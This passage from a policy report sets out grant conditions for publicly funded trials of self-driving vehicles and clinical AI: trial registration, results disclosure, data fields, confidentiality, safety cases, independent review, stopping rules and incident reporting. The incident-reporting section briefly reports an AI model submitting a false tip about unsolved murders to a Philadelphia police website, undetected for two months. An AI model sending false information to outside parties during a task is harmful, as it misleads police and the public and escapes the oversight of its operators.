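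Voluntary registration also misses many trials. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, found that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to only 52% in 2015, although leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication. A grant agreement can make registration a condition of the first payment.

The funding agreement should be public too. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld a dataset it had promised or the funder never asked for it. The funder should also publish later amendments and waivers, since these can weaken the original terms. The company can reasonably ask to black out prices and security details. Publication also helps small funders, because a town with one lawyer can copy terms that a national agency spent months negotiating.

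People who share a street with a test vehicle need a shorter, plain safety summary covering where and when the vehicle runs, how fast it goes, who can stop it, which situations it handles badly and whom to call after a problem. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) advises developers to publish a summary of their safety case once a vehicle has approval to drive itself (the next section explains how companies build a safety case). A funder could ask for this summary before a trial begins. The paper also recommends renewed safety checks when a trial starts to become an ordinary service, for instance because the company removes the safety driver, adds many more vehicles or begins carrying customers. The company should have to update its public summary before making any of those changes.

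Finally, the company should share a results report that covers every registered measure, including those on which the system failed. The report should also explain why a trial ended early. If a company planned a 50,000-mile trial and stopped after 8,000 miles, the reason may be the trial's most useful finding.

Funders can't assume that trial results will be made public. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) followed 316 registered studies that finished before 2021. Three years after completion, 251 of them (79%) had disclosed no results, either on the registry or in a journal. The share was lower for randomised trials, but still almost two-thirds. The search probably missed some papers because it relied on authors quoting their registration number, but it is unlikely to have missed most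 of them.

In the same study, 24% of the studies under the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had results posted on the registry, compared with 4% of the others. The regulated group had only 59 studies and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is consistent with legal duties working better than goodwill. Those duties still have to be enforced, and the FDA does not publicly track compliance, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue American trials by sponsor. It can do this only because the trials were registered. The FDA's latest step, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, was to send warning letters to two companies in October 2026.

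### Records for controlled access

A results report says how a trial went overall. To learn why, or to combine one trial with another, analysts need the underlying records.

| Record | What the company would supply | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Every collision, injury or patient harm, with time, place, severity and whether the system was in control | To investigate causes and count harm |
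| Near misses | Every event past a numerical threshold, such as coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision | To find hazards before anyone gets hurt |
| Human interventions | Every takeover by a driver or remote operator, or every AI reading that a doctor overruled, with a reason | To see how much of the safety came from people |
| Exposure data | Miles driven by date, road type and speed limit, or scans read by hospital | To turn counts into rates |
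| Software versions | The version in use at each moment, with a short note on each change | To tell whether an update helped or did harm |
| Performance by population group | Errors and exposure by age, sex, disability or skin tone, where relevant and lawful | To find harm that an average conceals |

Companies and regulators already produce some of this information, but it is incomplete. Sandhaus and colleagues point out that California collects crash reports as text documents with little detail, and that the event recorders now compulsory in highly automated European cars do not record detailed location, trajectory or time data. Even careful researchers omit basic facts. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 randomised trials of health AI and found that they consistently under-reported which version of the algorithm was tested.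 A hospital reading a trial report that omits the version can't tell whether the product on sale is the one that worked in the trial.

Human interventions are hard to interpret without knowing the reason for each one. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a bored one, so a falling count may reflect the driver rather than the software. The company should record what the driver saw and use a simulation to estimate whether a collision would have happened without the intervention.

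Measuring how well a tool works for each population group takes many cases. A fracture-detection tool might read 10,000 X-rays, of which 300 come from children and 20 of those show a fracture. Even if the tool finds all 20, its true miss rate among children could be as high as 14%. One hospital's pilot will seldom have enough cases to measure this well, but ten pilots that use the same age bands might if their results are combined. The UK Government's advice on self-driving vehicles proposes that the regulator collect fairness data across operators, and that each developer report how well its training data match the places where its vehicles will drive.

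Funders most easily forget exposure data, such as miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to estimate how often self-driving vehicles in the United States are involved in incidents with injury or damage. It had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's totals, Waymo's own figures and two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%. Averaging the two shares gave about 300 million miles driven by the end of 2025. Using only the 49% share would have given roughly 350 million, and using only the 68% share roughly 250 million.

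With that caveat, the framework's estimates put the incident rate at 9.4 per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage more than tripled, so the number of incidents almost doubled even though the rate fell by over 40%. Someone who saw only the counts would conclude that the vehicles were becoming more dangerous. The best public comparisons also depend on the company for mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* took crash data from the federal regulator's records but mileage from Waymo's website. A funder can do better by checking reported mileage against a sample of vehicle logs.

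### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a co-funded shuttle covers 50,000 miles without an injury crash. If injury crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the value of *r* at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−*rm*) = 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 50,000 miles, the bound is about 60 injury crashes per million miles.

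Human drivers do far better than that. On its safety page, Waymo gives a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for the areas where it operates, with data to June 2026. At that rate, an average driver would have an 83% chance of completing the shuttle's 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A system with ten times that crash rate would still have a 15% chance. The clean record is therefore very little evidence about whether the shuttle is safer than a human driver.

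Twenty comparable trials with clean records would total a million miles and lower the bound to 3 per million, just below the benchmark. The number of trials a funder needs depends heavily on the city.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Clean miles needed to get below it | Trials of 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 450,000 | 9 |
| All Waymo areas | 3.77 | 800,000 | 16 |
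| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.54 million | 31 |

National statistics set a much harder test. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American injury rate of 0.78 per million miles in 2018, which would take 77 clean trials to beat. That figure includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Waymo's benchmark covers only ordinary streets, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. A local benchmark like this is fairer to a city shuttle. But a company could pick whichever benchmark it beats, so the register entry should name one before the trial starts.

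The pool also has to include every trial. A single injury crash in the million miles raises the upper bound from 3 to about 4.7 per million, above the benchmark of 3.77. If the one company that had a crash never files its report, the other nineteen trials will appear to show that the vehicles beat human drivers. Registration guards against this by letting the analyst see that a twentieth trial exists.

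### When pooling misleads

A pooled bound describes the average rate over all the miles. If nineteen of the twenty systems never crash and the other has 60 injury crashes per million miles, the average is 3 per million, which equals the bound. A million miles without an injury crash therefore cannot rule out one very dangerous system among twenty. Pooled results can be used to judge a particular system only when the trials used the same system, or versions that behave alike, on similar roads, at similar speeds and under similar supervision. A 12-mph shuttle in a retirement community and a lorry on a rural highway differ in almost all of these ways.

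Human supervision is an especially easy detail to overlook. If a safety driver is on board, a clean record reflects both the driver and the software, so it can't be combined with the record from driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of self-driving and human crashes, uses self-driving data only from driverless operation. It also tests more than one assumption about which crashes the police would have recorded.

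The definition of a crash matters as much. American companies must report almost any contact between a self-driving vehicle and something else, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. Police data about human drivers would include few of those. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers also leave out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police records would not count the car either. An analyst can apply the same filters to a funded trial only if its incident records note whether the vehicle was parked, whether anything touched it and how hard the impact was.

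Pooled data from different systems can still answer questions about the whole programme, such as whether funded trials as a group injure more people than human drivers would over the same distance, but not which shuttle a city should buy. To estimate the risk of a single system, insurers can use credibility weighting, which starts from the group's record and gives the system's own record more weight as its miles accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to self-driving cars. It uses crash data by city and software version, but the mileage had to be estimated from company milestones, which leaves the crash rates uncertain. A grant condition requiring companies to report miles by version would have removed that problem.

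### Fixing the fields before the award

Pooling trial data works only if every trial records the same things in the same way, and a funder cannot arrange this after the trials have run. Vehicles do not keep everything their sensors detect. Sandhaus and colleagues describe engineers who set vehicles already in service to save particular situations, such as overtaking in a tunnel, and change the settings remotely as their interests change. If nobody sets a vehicle to save near misses with wheelchair users, there will be no record of them when the funder asks.

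The interviewees also said that the industry has no standard definition of a safety-critical event. One engineer's team treated a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, but another company might not. Another interviewee said that failed takeovers are not labeled in raw recordings, so anyone who wants to count them must first define them and then search for them. If twenty companies each did this in their own way, their near-miss rates would not be comparable.

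The funder should therefore put the field names, units, thresholds and file formats in the call for bids. Bidders can then include the work in their price, and the funder can mark down those that refuse, as an American programme did. The UK Government's advice is that the regulator should define one format for all developers. The Transportation Research Board's *Models for Data Sharing and Governance for Automated Vehicles and Shared Mobility* (2020) describes how several cities that had trouble managing hired scooters on their streets adopted the Mobility Data Specification, a common format in which operators send trip data to the city. The paper also found that governments were writing rules for new transport services separately from data standards, which suggests that a funder should look for an existing format before inventing one.

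The details belong in a data management plan, a document that says what the company will record, how it will check and store the records, who may see them and what happens to them afterwards. A useful plan would cover at least the following:

- each field, with its definition and an example
- the threshold that makes the vehicle save a near miss
- how often the company will deliver data, and to whom
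- which fields contain personal data or trade secrets, and why
- how long the company will keep the original recordings
- what the data work will cost and who pays for it

The plan should also name the people responsible. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, sharing data is politically difficult even inside a company, so the manager who signs the grant agreement may not control the team that holds the logs.

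A funder can test the data-sharing plan cheaply by asking for a sample file before the trial carries passengers. The company drives the route for a day, stages a takeover and a near miss, and delivers the records in the agreed format. If the file lacks software versions, the funder finds out while the company still wants permission to start and so has a reason to add them.

Fixed fields have drawbacks. A format written for shuttles may suit delivery robots poorly, and a company may record only what the form requires and ignore a new kind of hazard. A short compulsory core, an open field for anything unexpected and a yearly review would limit both problems. The funder should request only data it plans to use. The Transportation Research Board advises starting from the uses a government has in mind. Unused data still costs money to prepare and can leak.

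### Trade secrets

Most of the people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed thought their companies could solve the problem of privacy, which companies often give as the reason for withholding data. They worried more that the data would reveal how a company defines safety, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its vehicles tend to fail, and when legal responsibility might pass between the driver and the company. One engineer added that some recordings come from unreleased prototypes and sensors.

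Different kinds of company secret deserve different treatment. A competitor could profit from the design of an unreleased sensor, and the public loses little if it stays confidential. Evidence about where the vehicle fails, or who was in control before a crash, is also commercially sensitive, but it is what the funder is paying to learn. A funder that accepted every claim of confidential business information would protect companies from embarrassment and liability as well as from competitors.

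Governments would do better to make the company claim confidentiality field by field before the award, with a reason and an expiry date for each claim. The agreement can then list what is never confidential: the number of incidents, the miles driven, the software version and the result on each registered measure. Nobody can check a safety claim without the mileage. Rivals may learn something from it about the size of a company's operation, but Waymo already publishes its mileage by city.

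### Personal data

The Transportation Research Board warns that precise pick-up and drop-off data can be used to re-identify passengers even after their names are removed. Re-identification is easier in small trials. On the one-mile loop that Beep's shuttle runs around a retirement community in Contra Costa County, a neighbour might recognise a rider from a stop and a time of day. The county's planned service for hospital patients raises a more serious problem, because a trip record would reveal that the passenger went to hospital.

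The recordings also capture bystanders, who never agreed to any terms of use. The UK Government advises anonymising faces at the point of collection. This protects people well, but an investigator may later need to see whether a pedestrian was looking at the vehicle. Companies could blur ordinary footage immediately and keep unblurred clips only of collisions and serious near misses, under controlled access and for a fixed period.

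Privacy law can limit what a funder may collect and publish. The Transportation Research Board notes that Europe's data protection regulation and California's privacy act have opt-out provisions that could affect data sharing from self-driving vehicles. The funding agreement should settle the legal basis for each use of the data before the trial, and riders should hear about it before they board. A company that promised riders never to share their data will have difficulty giving the records to the funder later.

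### Freedom of information

Once a public body holds a record, anyone may be able to ask for it. The Transportation Research Board points out that American open-records laws vary from place to place, so a public body cannot guarantee that particular data will stay private. A company may take a greater risk by sharing crash footage with a city in one state than with a city in another.

The wording of the grant can affect whether information is disclosed. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal agencies may withhold commercial information that its owner keeps private and supplied under an assurance of privacy. An official who promises confidentiality for "all data" may therefore give the company legal protection it would not otherwise have. The promise should cover only the listed fields. Britain's Freedom of Information Act also protects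 trade secrets and commercial interests, but the authority must weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. A British funder therefore can't promise absolute secrecy, and it should tell bidders so in the call.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Redaction works when the sensitive part is separate from the useful part. An analyst doesn't need the number plate in a crash report, but deleting the time and place, which may protect the rider, makes the report useless for redesigning the junction. Companies can also redact too much, so someone outside the company needs to be able to compare the redacted version with the original.

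Delaying publication works for secrets that lose their value over time. The design of an unreleased sensor matters much less to competitors once the product is on sale, so a company could reasonably withhold a technical annex about it for a year. But delay doesn't protect patients, whose hospital visits are just as private a year later, and it is too slow for newly discovered hazards, which other developers need to hear about within weeks.

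Aggregation, or publishing totals in place of individual records, protects people only in large groups. A monthly figure for "riders over 85" reveals a great deal if there were two of them. Totals can also hide important changes. Suppose a shuttle averages two takeovers per thousand miles for eleven months, then an update raises the rate to six in the twelfth. If the shuttle drives the same distance each month, the yearly average is 2.3, which looks like a small change. Aggregation is right for the public report, provided analysts elsewhere can see the monthly figures by software version.

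A secure analysis room preserves the most detail. Approved analysts work on the records inside a controlled computer system, and staff check their results before release. This suits video, patient records and precise locations, but it is expensive and slow, and outsiders cannot easily reproduce the findings. The greatest danger is that the company controls access. If it can choose the analysts or veto what they publish, it can protect its reputation as well as its trade secrets. The funder or an independent host should approve the analysts, and the company should get a short period to point out trade secrets in a draft, but no power to block a conclusion.

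Universities could run such rooms. Sandhaus and colleagues propose universities as intermediaries, provided they reject any agreement that does not commit the company to publishing adequate, replicable data. A small funder might share a room with others, since a city with a single shuttle trial can hardly justify building its own.

Some interviewees preferred federated learning, in which no data leave the company. Several companies train a shared model, each on its own records, and exchange only what the model has learned. This could help competitors improve their software together, but it is a poor substitute for giving a funder access, because the funder needs to open individual records to find out whether the company left any out.

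### Who should own the data afterwards?

The company can usually keep its raw logs and software, but the funder needs a permanent, free licence to use the agreed records, combine them with those from other trials, and share them with regulators and approved researchers. American federal grant rules give the government the right to obtain, publish and reuse data produced under an award for federal purposes. A city or a national agency elsewhere may have to write that right into its own agreement. If the grant goes to a public body, that body's contract with the company has to include the licence too.

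The licence should let anyone, including competitors, reuse the public documents freely. It should limit use of the controlled records to named purposes, such as safety research, evaluation and rule-making. The Transportation Research Board found that governments lack a consistent approach to police requests for mobility data. Without a clear rule, police could use a shuttle rider's travel history in a criminal investigation unrelated to the trial.

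The agreement should also limit how the company uses data that the government contributes. If a hospital supplies 100,000 X-rays for a pilot, the agreement should say that the hospital keeps control of them, that the company may use them only for the trial, and that the company must delete them when the trial ends. Deleting the images does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so the agreement must also say whether the company may keep and sell the improved model and, if so, what the hospital gets in return.

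A right to data is of little use if the company has shut down, as Argo AI, a self-driving developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, did in 2022. A funder can protect itself by having the company deposit its records, and the definitions needed to read them, with an independent host every quarter during the trial. It can also make the data licence binding on anyone who buys the business.

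## Which safety conditions should funding depend on?

Records deposited with an independent host help investigators after a crash, but by then someone may be hurt. Before the trial starts, a funder can require the company to show that the trial is acceptably safe. The usual way to do this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

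### Building a safety case for an automated bus

*Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020) is the first edition of PAS 1881, a British specification for the safety cases of automated-vehicle trials. The company lists anything that could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each hazard is. It then chooses controls and gathers evidence that they work, until the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning the cost of any further measure would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removed.

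Suppose an automated bus will carry visitors around a hospital campus with a safety driver on board. One hazard is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked ambulance when the bus is 8 metres away. The distance the bus needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the braking rate. Assume that the bus brakes at 5 m/s², and that the software takes half a second to react and the driver 1.5 seconds.

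| Speed | Stopping distance if the software reacts | Stopping distance if only the driver reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 12.5 m | 21.4 m |
| 10 mph | 4.2 m | 8.7 m |
| 8 mph | 3.1 m | 6.6 m |

At 20 mph, the bus hits the pedestrian whether the software or the driver brakes. At 10 mph, the software can stop the bus in time but the driver can't, so the driver can't serve as a backup if the software fails to detect the pedestrian. The company therefore has to limit the bus to 8 mph on that stretch or get the ambulances moved. Fowler's specification requires evidence that the safety driver has enough time to diagnose a problem and respond, and a calculation like this provides some of that evidence.

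The company also has to test its assumptions. It might push a dummy in front of the bus on a test track 60 times. Even if the bus stops every time, the failure rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three from the previous section, so the company needs more runs, in sunshine, in rain and at dusk. Controls can also create new hazards, as the second row below shows.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence |
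|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hidden by an ambulance | 8 mph limit beside the ambulance bays | Track tests with a dummy, with the software on and off |
| Hard braking throws a passenger | Everyone sits and wears a belt | Braking tests, and camera checks that passengers comply |
| Safety driver stops paying attention | Short shifts and an alert when the driver looks away | Response times in unannounced drills |
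| Software update changes how the bus brakes | No update goes live until the bus repeats the track tests | Test results filed by software version |
| Firefighters can't disable the bus | Emergency plan agreed with the fire service | A rehearsal on the real vehicle |

Safety conditions should cover more than collisions. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats road danger, passenger safeguarding and dealings with the emergency services as separate criteria for allowing driverless services. A bus without staff has nobody on board to help if a passenger falls ill or threatens another.

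A hospital can use the same method for software. If a tool might miss a fracture, one control is to have a radiologist read each scan before seeing the tool's answer. The evidence would have to cover whether radiologists still do this on busy nights.

### Who should review it?

A company writes its safety case to get permission for a trial, so it has reason to stop looking for hazards once the argument seems complete. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing fourteen people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the manufacturer's safety case had left many hazards unresolved, and that people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases, still uses the Nimrod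 to teach common pitfalls.

Outside review of British vehicle trials is patchy. TRL, a transport research company, says in its guidance *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials* that councils and landowners are likely to ask for the route assessment and the emergency plan. Insurers look at where the vehicle will operate, how the safety drivers train and how safe the system is. Each sees the part that concerns it, and none has to judge the safety argument as a whole. Some of these reviewers have never seen an automated vehicle operate, so TRL advises companies to educate them. A council that learns about the technology only from the applicant is in a poor position to challenge the applicant's claims.

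The funder, not the company, should therefore appoint one reviewer for the whole safety case, because a reviewer who depends on companies for work has reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from taking away the factory's choice. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a safety argument.

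A funder could copy the arrangement by keeping a panel of qualified reviewers, assigning one to each trial and paying them a fixed fee. The company could object to a reviewer who works for a competitor, but could not pick the replacement. In a small field, most experts will have some ties to declare. TRL, for example, co-wrote PAS 1881, was a partner in a trial that the government part-funded, and sells safety services to trial companies.

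The reviewer needs to run or observe tests as well as read the company's evidence. For pilots without a safety driver, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes how British government agencies audit the company's processes, assess the evidence in its safety case and run their own spot tests. They also visit the operations centre before launch. A reviewer of the hospital bus could choose ten of the track tests and watch the company repeat them.

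The grant agreement should also tell the reviewer which safety standard to apply. Fowler's specification requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, the British trial code allows no "unreasonable risk", and the driverless scheme requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A bus could meet the driverless scheme's standard and still fail Fowler's if a cheap barrier would make it safer.

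### What does the law already require?

British law imposes few requirements on a trial with a safety driver. According to the November 2023 version of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice*, the company needs a driver or operator ready to take control, a roadworthy vehicle and insurance. It does not need a permit or a bond. The rest of the code, including the safety case, is guidance.

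The driverless scheme is much stricter. The company needs a vehicle special order, a legal exemption that the government can revoke if the company breaks its conditions. A taxi-like or bus-like service also needs a passenger permit, which requires consent from the local licensing or bus-franchising authority. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) adds that a breach may count against the company in future applications. The law is therefore weakest for trials with a safety driver on board, which is how most companies start.

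In the European Union, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. Testing in real-world conditions does not get that exemption, under a clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Articles 60 and 61 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, let companies test certain high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox on these main conditions:

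- a national authority approves a testing plan, and thirty days' silence counts as approval unless national law says otherwise
- the test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six more
- people who take part give informed consent, with an exception for some law-enforcement tests, and can withdraw
- qualified staff oversee the system, and can reverse or disregard its outputs
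- the company reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it can't fix the problem
- the company has a procedure for promptly recalling the system

These rules originally covered only systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose or field of use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is one example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the rules to AI in regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August as the date for the wider testing rules. Road vehicles still fall mostly under separate vehicle-approval law.

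The same amendments postponed many of the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A funder could require those duties, such as risk management and record-keeping, in trials that start before then. Companies will have to prepare for them anyway, so the extra cost should be modest.

For clinical AI, the right funding conditions depend largely on whether the product is already approved. A company that tests an unapproved medical device on patients usually needs clearance from both a regulator and an ethics committee. In Britain, it must normally notify the medicines regulator 60 days before it begins. Under EU device rules, it must tell the authorities within 24 hours if it halts a study for safety reasons. But a hospital can usually pilot an approved fracture-detection tool for its intended purpose without a new clinical investigation.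 England's health service requires clinical safety cases from both the maker and the hospital, but neither has to send its case to an outside reviewer. Governments could make independent review of these safety cases a condition of funding such pilots.

### How a grant makes guidance binding

The British code already has some legal force. The department warns in the code that failure to follow it may be relevant to liability, and Ben Gardner of the law firm Pinsent Masons said of the 2019 edition that a court could take such failure as a sign of negligence. But a court considers negligence only after someone has been hurt. A grant agreement can make following the code a condition of starting the trial and getting paid.

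The funder has to rewrite each of the code's recommendations as a duty that someone can check. A clause saying that "the recipient shall follow the code" would not be enough, because much of the code consists of things companies "should consider" or are "encouraged" to do. A company that considers a second safety driver and decides against one has followed the code.

| Code of practice, 2023 text | Possible grant condition |
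|---|---|
| Companies are expected to develop a safety case before the trial | No public running, and no payment for it, until the funder's reviewer accepts the safety case in writing |
| They should publish a shortened version | The company publishes it 30 days before the first run and updates it before each expansion |
| A suggested minimum of 30 seconds of data before an incident and 15 seconds after | The vehicle saves this data for every collision and near miss, and the company proves it with a sample file |
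| They are encouraged to agree plans for pausing or ending the trial | The agreement lists the events that stop the trial and who may restart it |
| They should report regularly on performance | The company reports on fixed dates, in a fixed format |

British trial teams have published several of these shortened safety cases, which the next section examines.

The agreement should also name the edition of the code it relies on. According to the update note on the code's home page, the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the revision of 24 June 2026 simplified the safety-driver requirements, made the terminology more consistent and updated the contacts. The note mentions no change to safety cases. If a grant refers only to "the code", both sides will be unsure whether a revision during the trial changes their duties.

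The current edition of PAS 1881, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), applies where a safety driver or operator sits inside the vehicle. The 2020 edition also covered remote operators. A grant that requires "PAS 1881" for a remotely supervised shuttle would therefore now refer to a specification that doesn't cover it.

Not every recommendation suits every trial. Under the *Automated vehicle trial guidelines* from Australia's National Transport Commission, a company must explain how it has addressed each relevant criterion, and say which criteria do not apply and why. A funder could require the same, provided that its reviewer, not the company, has the final say on what applies.

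### One responsible party, with insurance

A single bus trial can involve a county that holds the grant, a company that runs the service, another that built the vehicle and a third that wrote the software. After a crash, each may blame the others. Fowler's specification therefore gives one organisation ownership of the safety case and requires a named person to be responsible for compliance with it. A funder should also require that this person can stop the trial at any time without asking a commercial manager.

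The responsible organisation must also be able to pay for the harm it causes. A small start-up may have few assets beyond the grant. British law already requires motor insurance, and in the driverless scheme the policy must state the use and duration of the pilot and cover harm to third parties. The same terms would suit any funded trial, because an ordinary fleet policy might exclude experimental software. A hospital pilot needs a separate check on whether the hospital's insurance or the company's would pay if a missed fracture led to a claim.

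### Expanding in stages

The code recommends that companies test on the bench and in simulation, then on a closed track, and only then on public roads. Funders can require further stages of testing once the bus is on the road.

| Stage | What the company may do | What it must show to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the bus on a closed track | It passes every test in the safety case |
| 2 | Run it empty on the campus | 1,000 miles with complete records and a reason for every takeover |
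| 3 | Carry passengers in daylight | Three months without triggering a stopping rule, and a successful emergency drill |
| 4 | Add evening services and a second bus | A revised safety case that covers darkness and the larger fleet |

A thousand miles of driving provides almost no information about the crash rate, as the previous section showed. But it can show whether the controls work in practice, for example whether the bus keeps to 8 mph beside the ambulances and whether drivers stay alert on the last lap of a shift.

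Someone has to decide in writing whether each stage of a funded trial can go ahead. Under the AI Act, an authority's silence can count as approval, which protects companies from slow officials but lets a test start even if nobody has read the plan. For a funded trial, silence should count as refusal. In return, the funder could promise a decision within fifteen working days and cover the company's staff costs if the decision is late.

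### Deciding in advance when to stop

After a near miss, some of the people deciding whether to continue will have worked on the trial for two years, and they will find reasons to carry on. Fowler's specification therefore requires "abort criteria", which say what kind of incident halts the trial until a safety review is complete. Some are simple, such as an injury, a failure of the driver's override, or an unapproved software change.

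Near misses need a numerical threshold, since a few will happen in any trial. Suppose the hospital bus drives 5,000 miles a month and the safety case allows one near miss per thousand miles, or five a month on average. If near misses occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the funder can use it to calculate how well a threshold would perform.

| Pause after this many near misses in a month | Chance of a needless pause during a year | Chance of a pause in the first month if the rate doubles | The same, if the rate triples |
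|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 54% | 93% |
| 12 | 6% | 30% | 82% |

The lower threshold detects a dangerous change sooner but has about a one-in-three chance of stopping a safe bus at some point in the year. That risk is probably worth accepting if a pause means losing a week of service. The same threshold would be too strict for ending the trial, so the agreement should set separate rules for pausing and termination. The reviewer should decide when a paused trial restarts.

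A threshold also gives the company a reason to count fewer near misses. The measurable definition in the previous section helps prevent this, as does a rule that hiding a near miss ends the trial.

### How quickly should a company report an incident?

Existing deadlines vary widely. The clock usually starts when the company learns of the event.

| Rules | First report due |
|---|---|
| British driverless scheme, safety events such as collisions | 24 hours, with a fuller report within 30 days |
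| British driverless scheme, cyber-security incidents | 72 hours, with a fuller report within 30 days |
| EU AI Act (2024 text), serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| American device studies, unexpected serious effects | 10 working days |

For a funded trial, 24 hours is a reasonable deadline for reporting the basic facts of an injury or collision, because other vehicles with the same software may still be on the road. The explanation can follow within 30 days. The British code sets no such deadline for trials with a safety driver.

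All these deadlines start when the company finds out about an incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to find out. In July 2026, outside any funded trial, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A 24-hour deadline would not have shortened the part of that delay before Anthropic noticed.

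Funders need to set a deadline for reviewing logs as well as one for reporting what the review finds. If a company must review its logs every seven days, finish each review within two days and report within one, the funder should hear of any event visible in the logs within ten days. For an AI agent that can send messages or fill in forms, the review has to cover everything the agent sent outside the company.

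The Philadelphia tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to trace it. A funded agent should identify itself and give a contact in every message to an outsider, so that the outsider can be the first to report a problem. The company should also have to tell any person or organization affected by a problem, not only the funder.

### Notice to people affected

Signs along the route and a letter to nearby homes should show when the trial begins, who runs it and where to find the plain safety summary described in the previous section. Under the code, companies should give special thought to more vulnerable road users, including children, people with impaired sight or hearing, and horse riders. Some people won't be able to see the signs, so a trial on a hospital campus might also need staff at the crossings in the first weeks.

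The emergency services need more detail. Fowler's specification suggests telling them how to disable the vehicle, where its battery isolation points are and where they can safely cut. They should get this information before the first public run, early enough for the plan to be changed.

Telling people about a trial is a limited safeguard because some of them can't avoid it, such as a patient who has to take the bus to the hospital. Putting up a sign also doesn't transfer the company's responsibility to pedestrians.

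### Planning how to withdraw the system

A stopping rule works only if stopping is practical. If the hospital has cancelled its old minibus, pausing the automated one leaves patients stranded, so managers will be reluctant to pause it. Radiologists who have cut their hours because of an AI tool can't take back the work immediately.

The withdrawal plan should specify what will replace the system within hours, who will pay for the replacement, and who will remove any vehicles and signs. In the trial's first month, a hospital could rehearse the plan by running for one day without the AI. The grant budget should cover the replacement, since a bankrupt company won't pay for it.

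### Can a funder with a stake in success judge safety?

Britain's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit that exists to develop the industry, sponsored PAS 1881, has part-funded trials, and receives notice of trials under the code. It also joins talks with companies before they apply to the driverless scheme. The government brought commercial pilots forward by a year and, according to Jones Day, forecasts that the industry could be worth £42 billion by 2035. Officials therefore have reasons to want the trials to go ahead, though this doesn't show that they have approved anything unsafe.

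A funder would reply that it has even more reason to avoid a death, which could end the whole programme. But a short trial rarely exposes a bad decision, while an official who delays a trial hears complaints at once. A bus with twice the injury crash rate of the human benchmark in the previous section would still have a 69% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

Governments have separated safety oversight from promotion before. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the Nimrod review, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority to oversee safety independently of the people who bought and flew the aircraft.

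| Remedy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A safety team inside the funder | Cheap and quick | Answers to the same minister or mayor |
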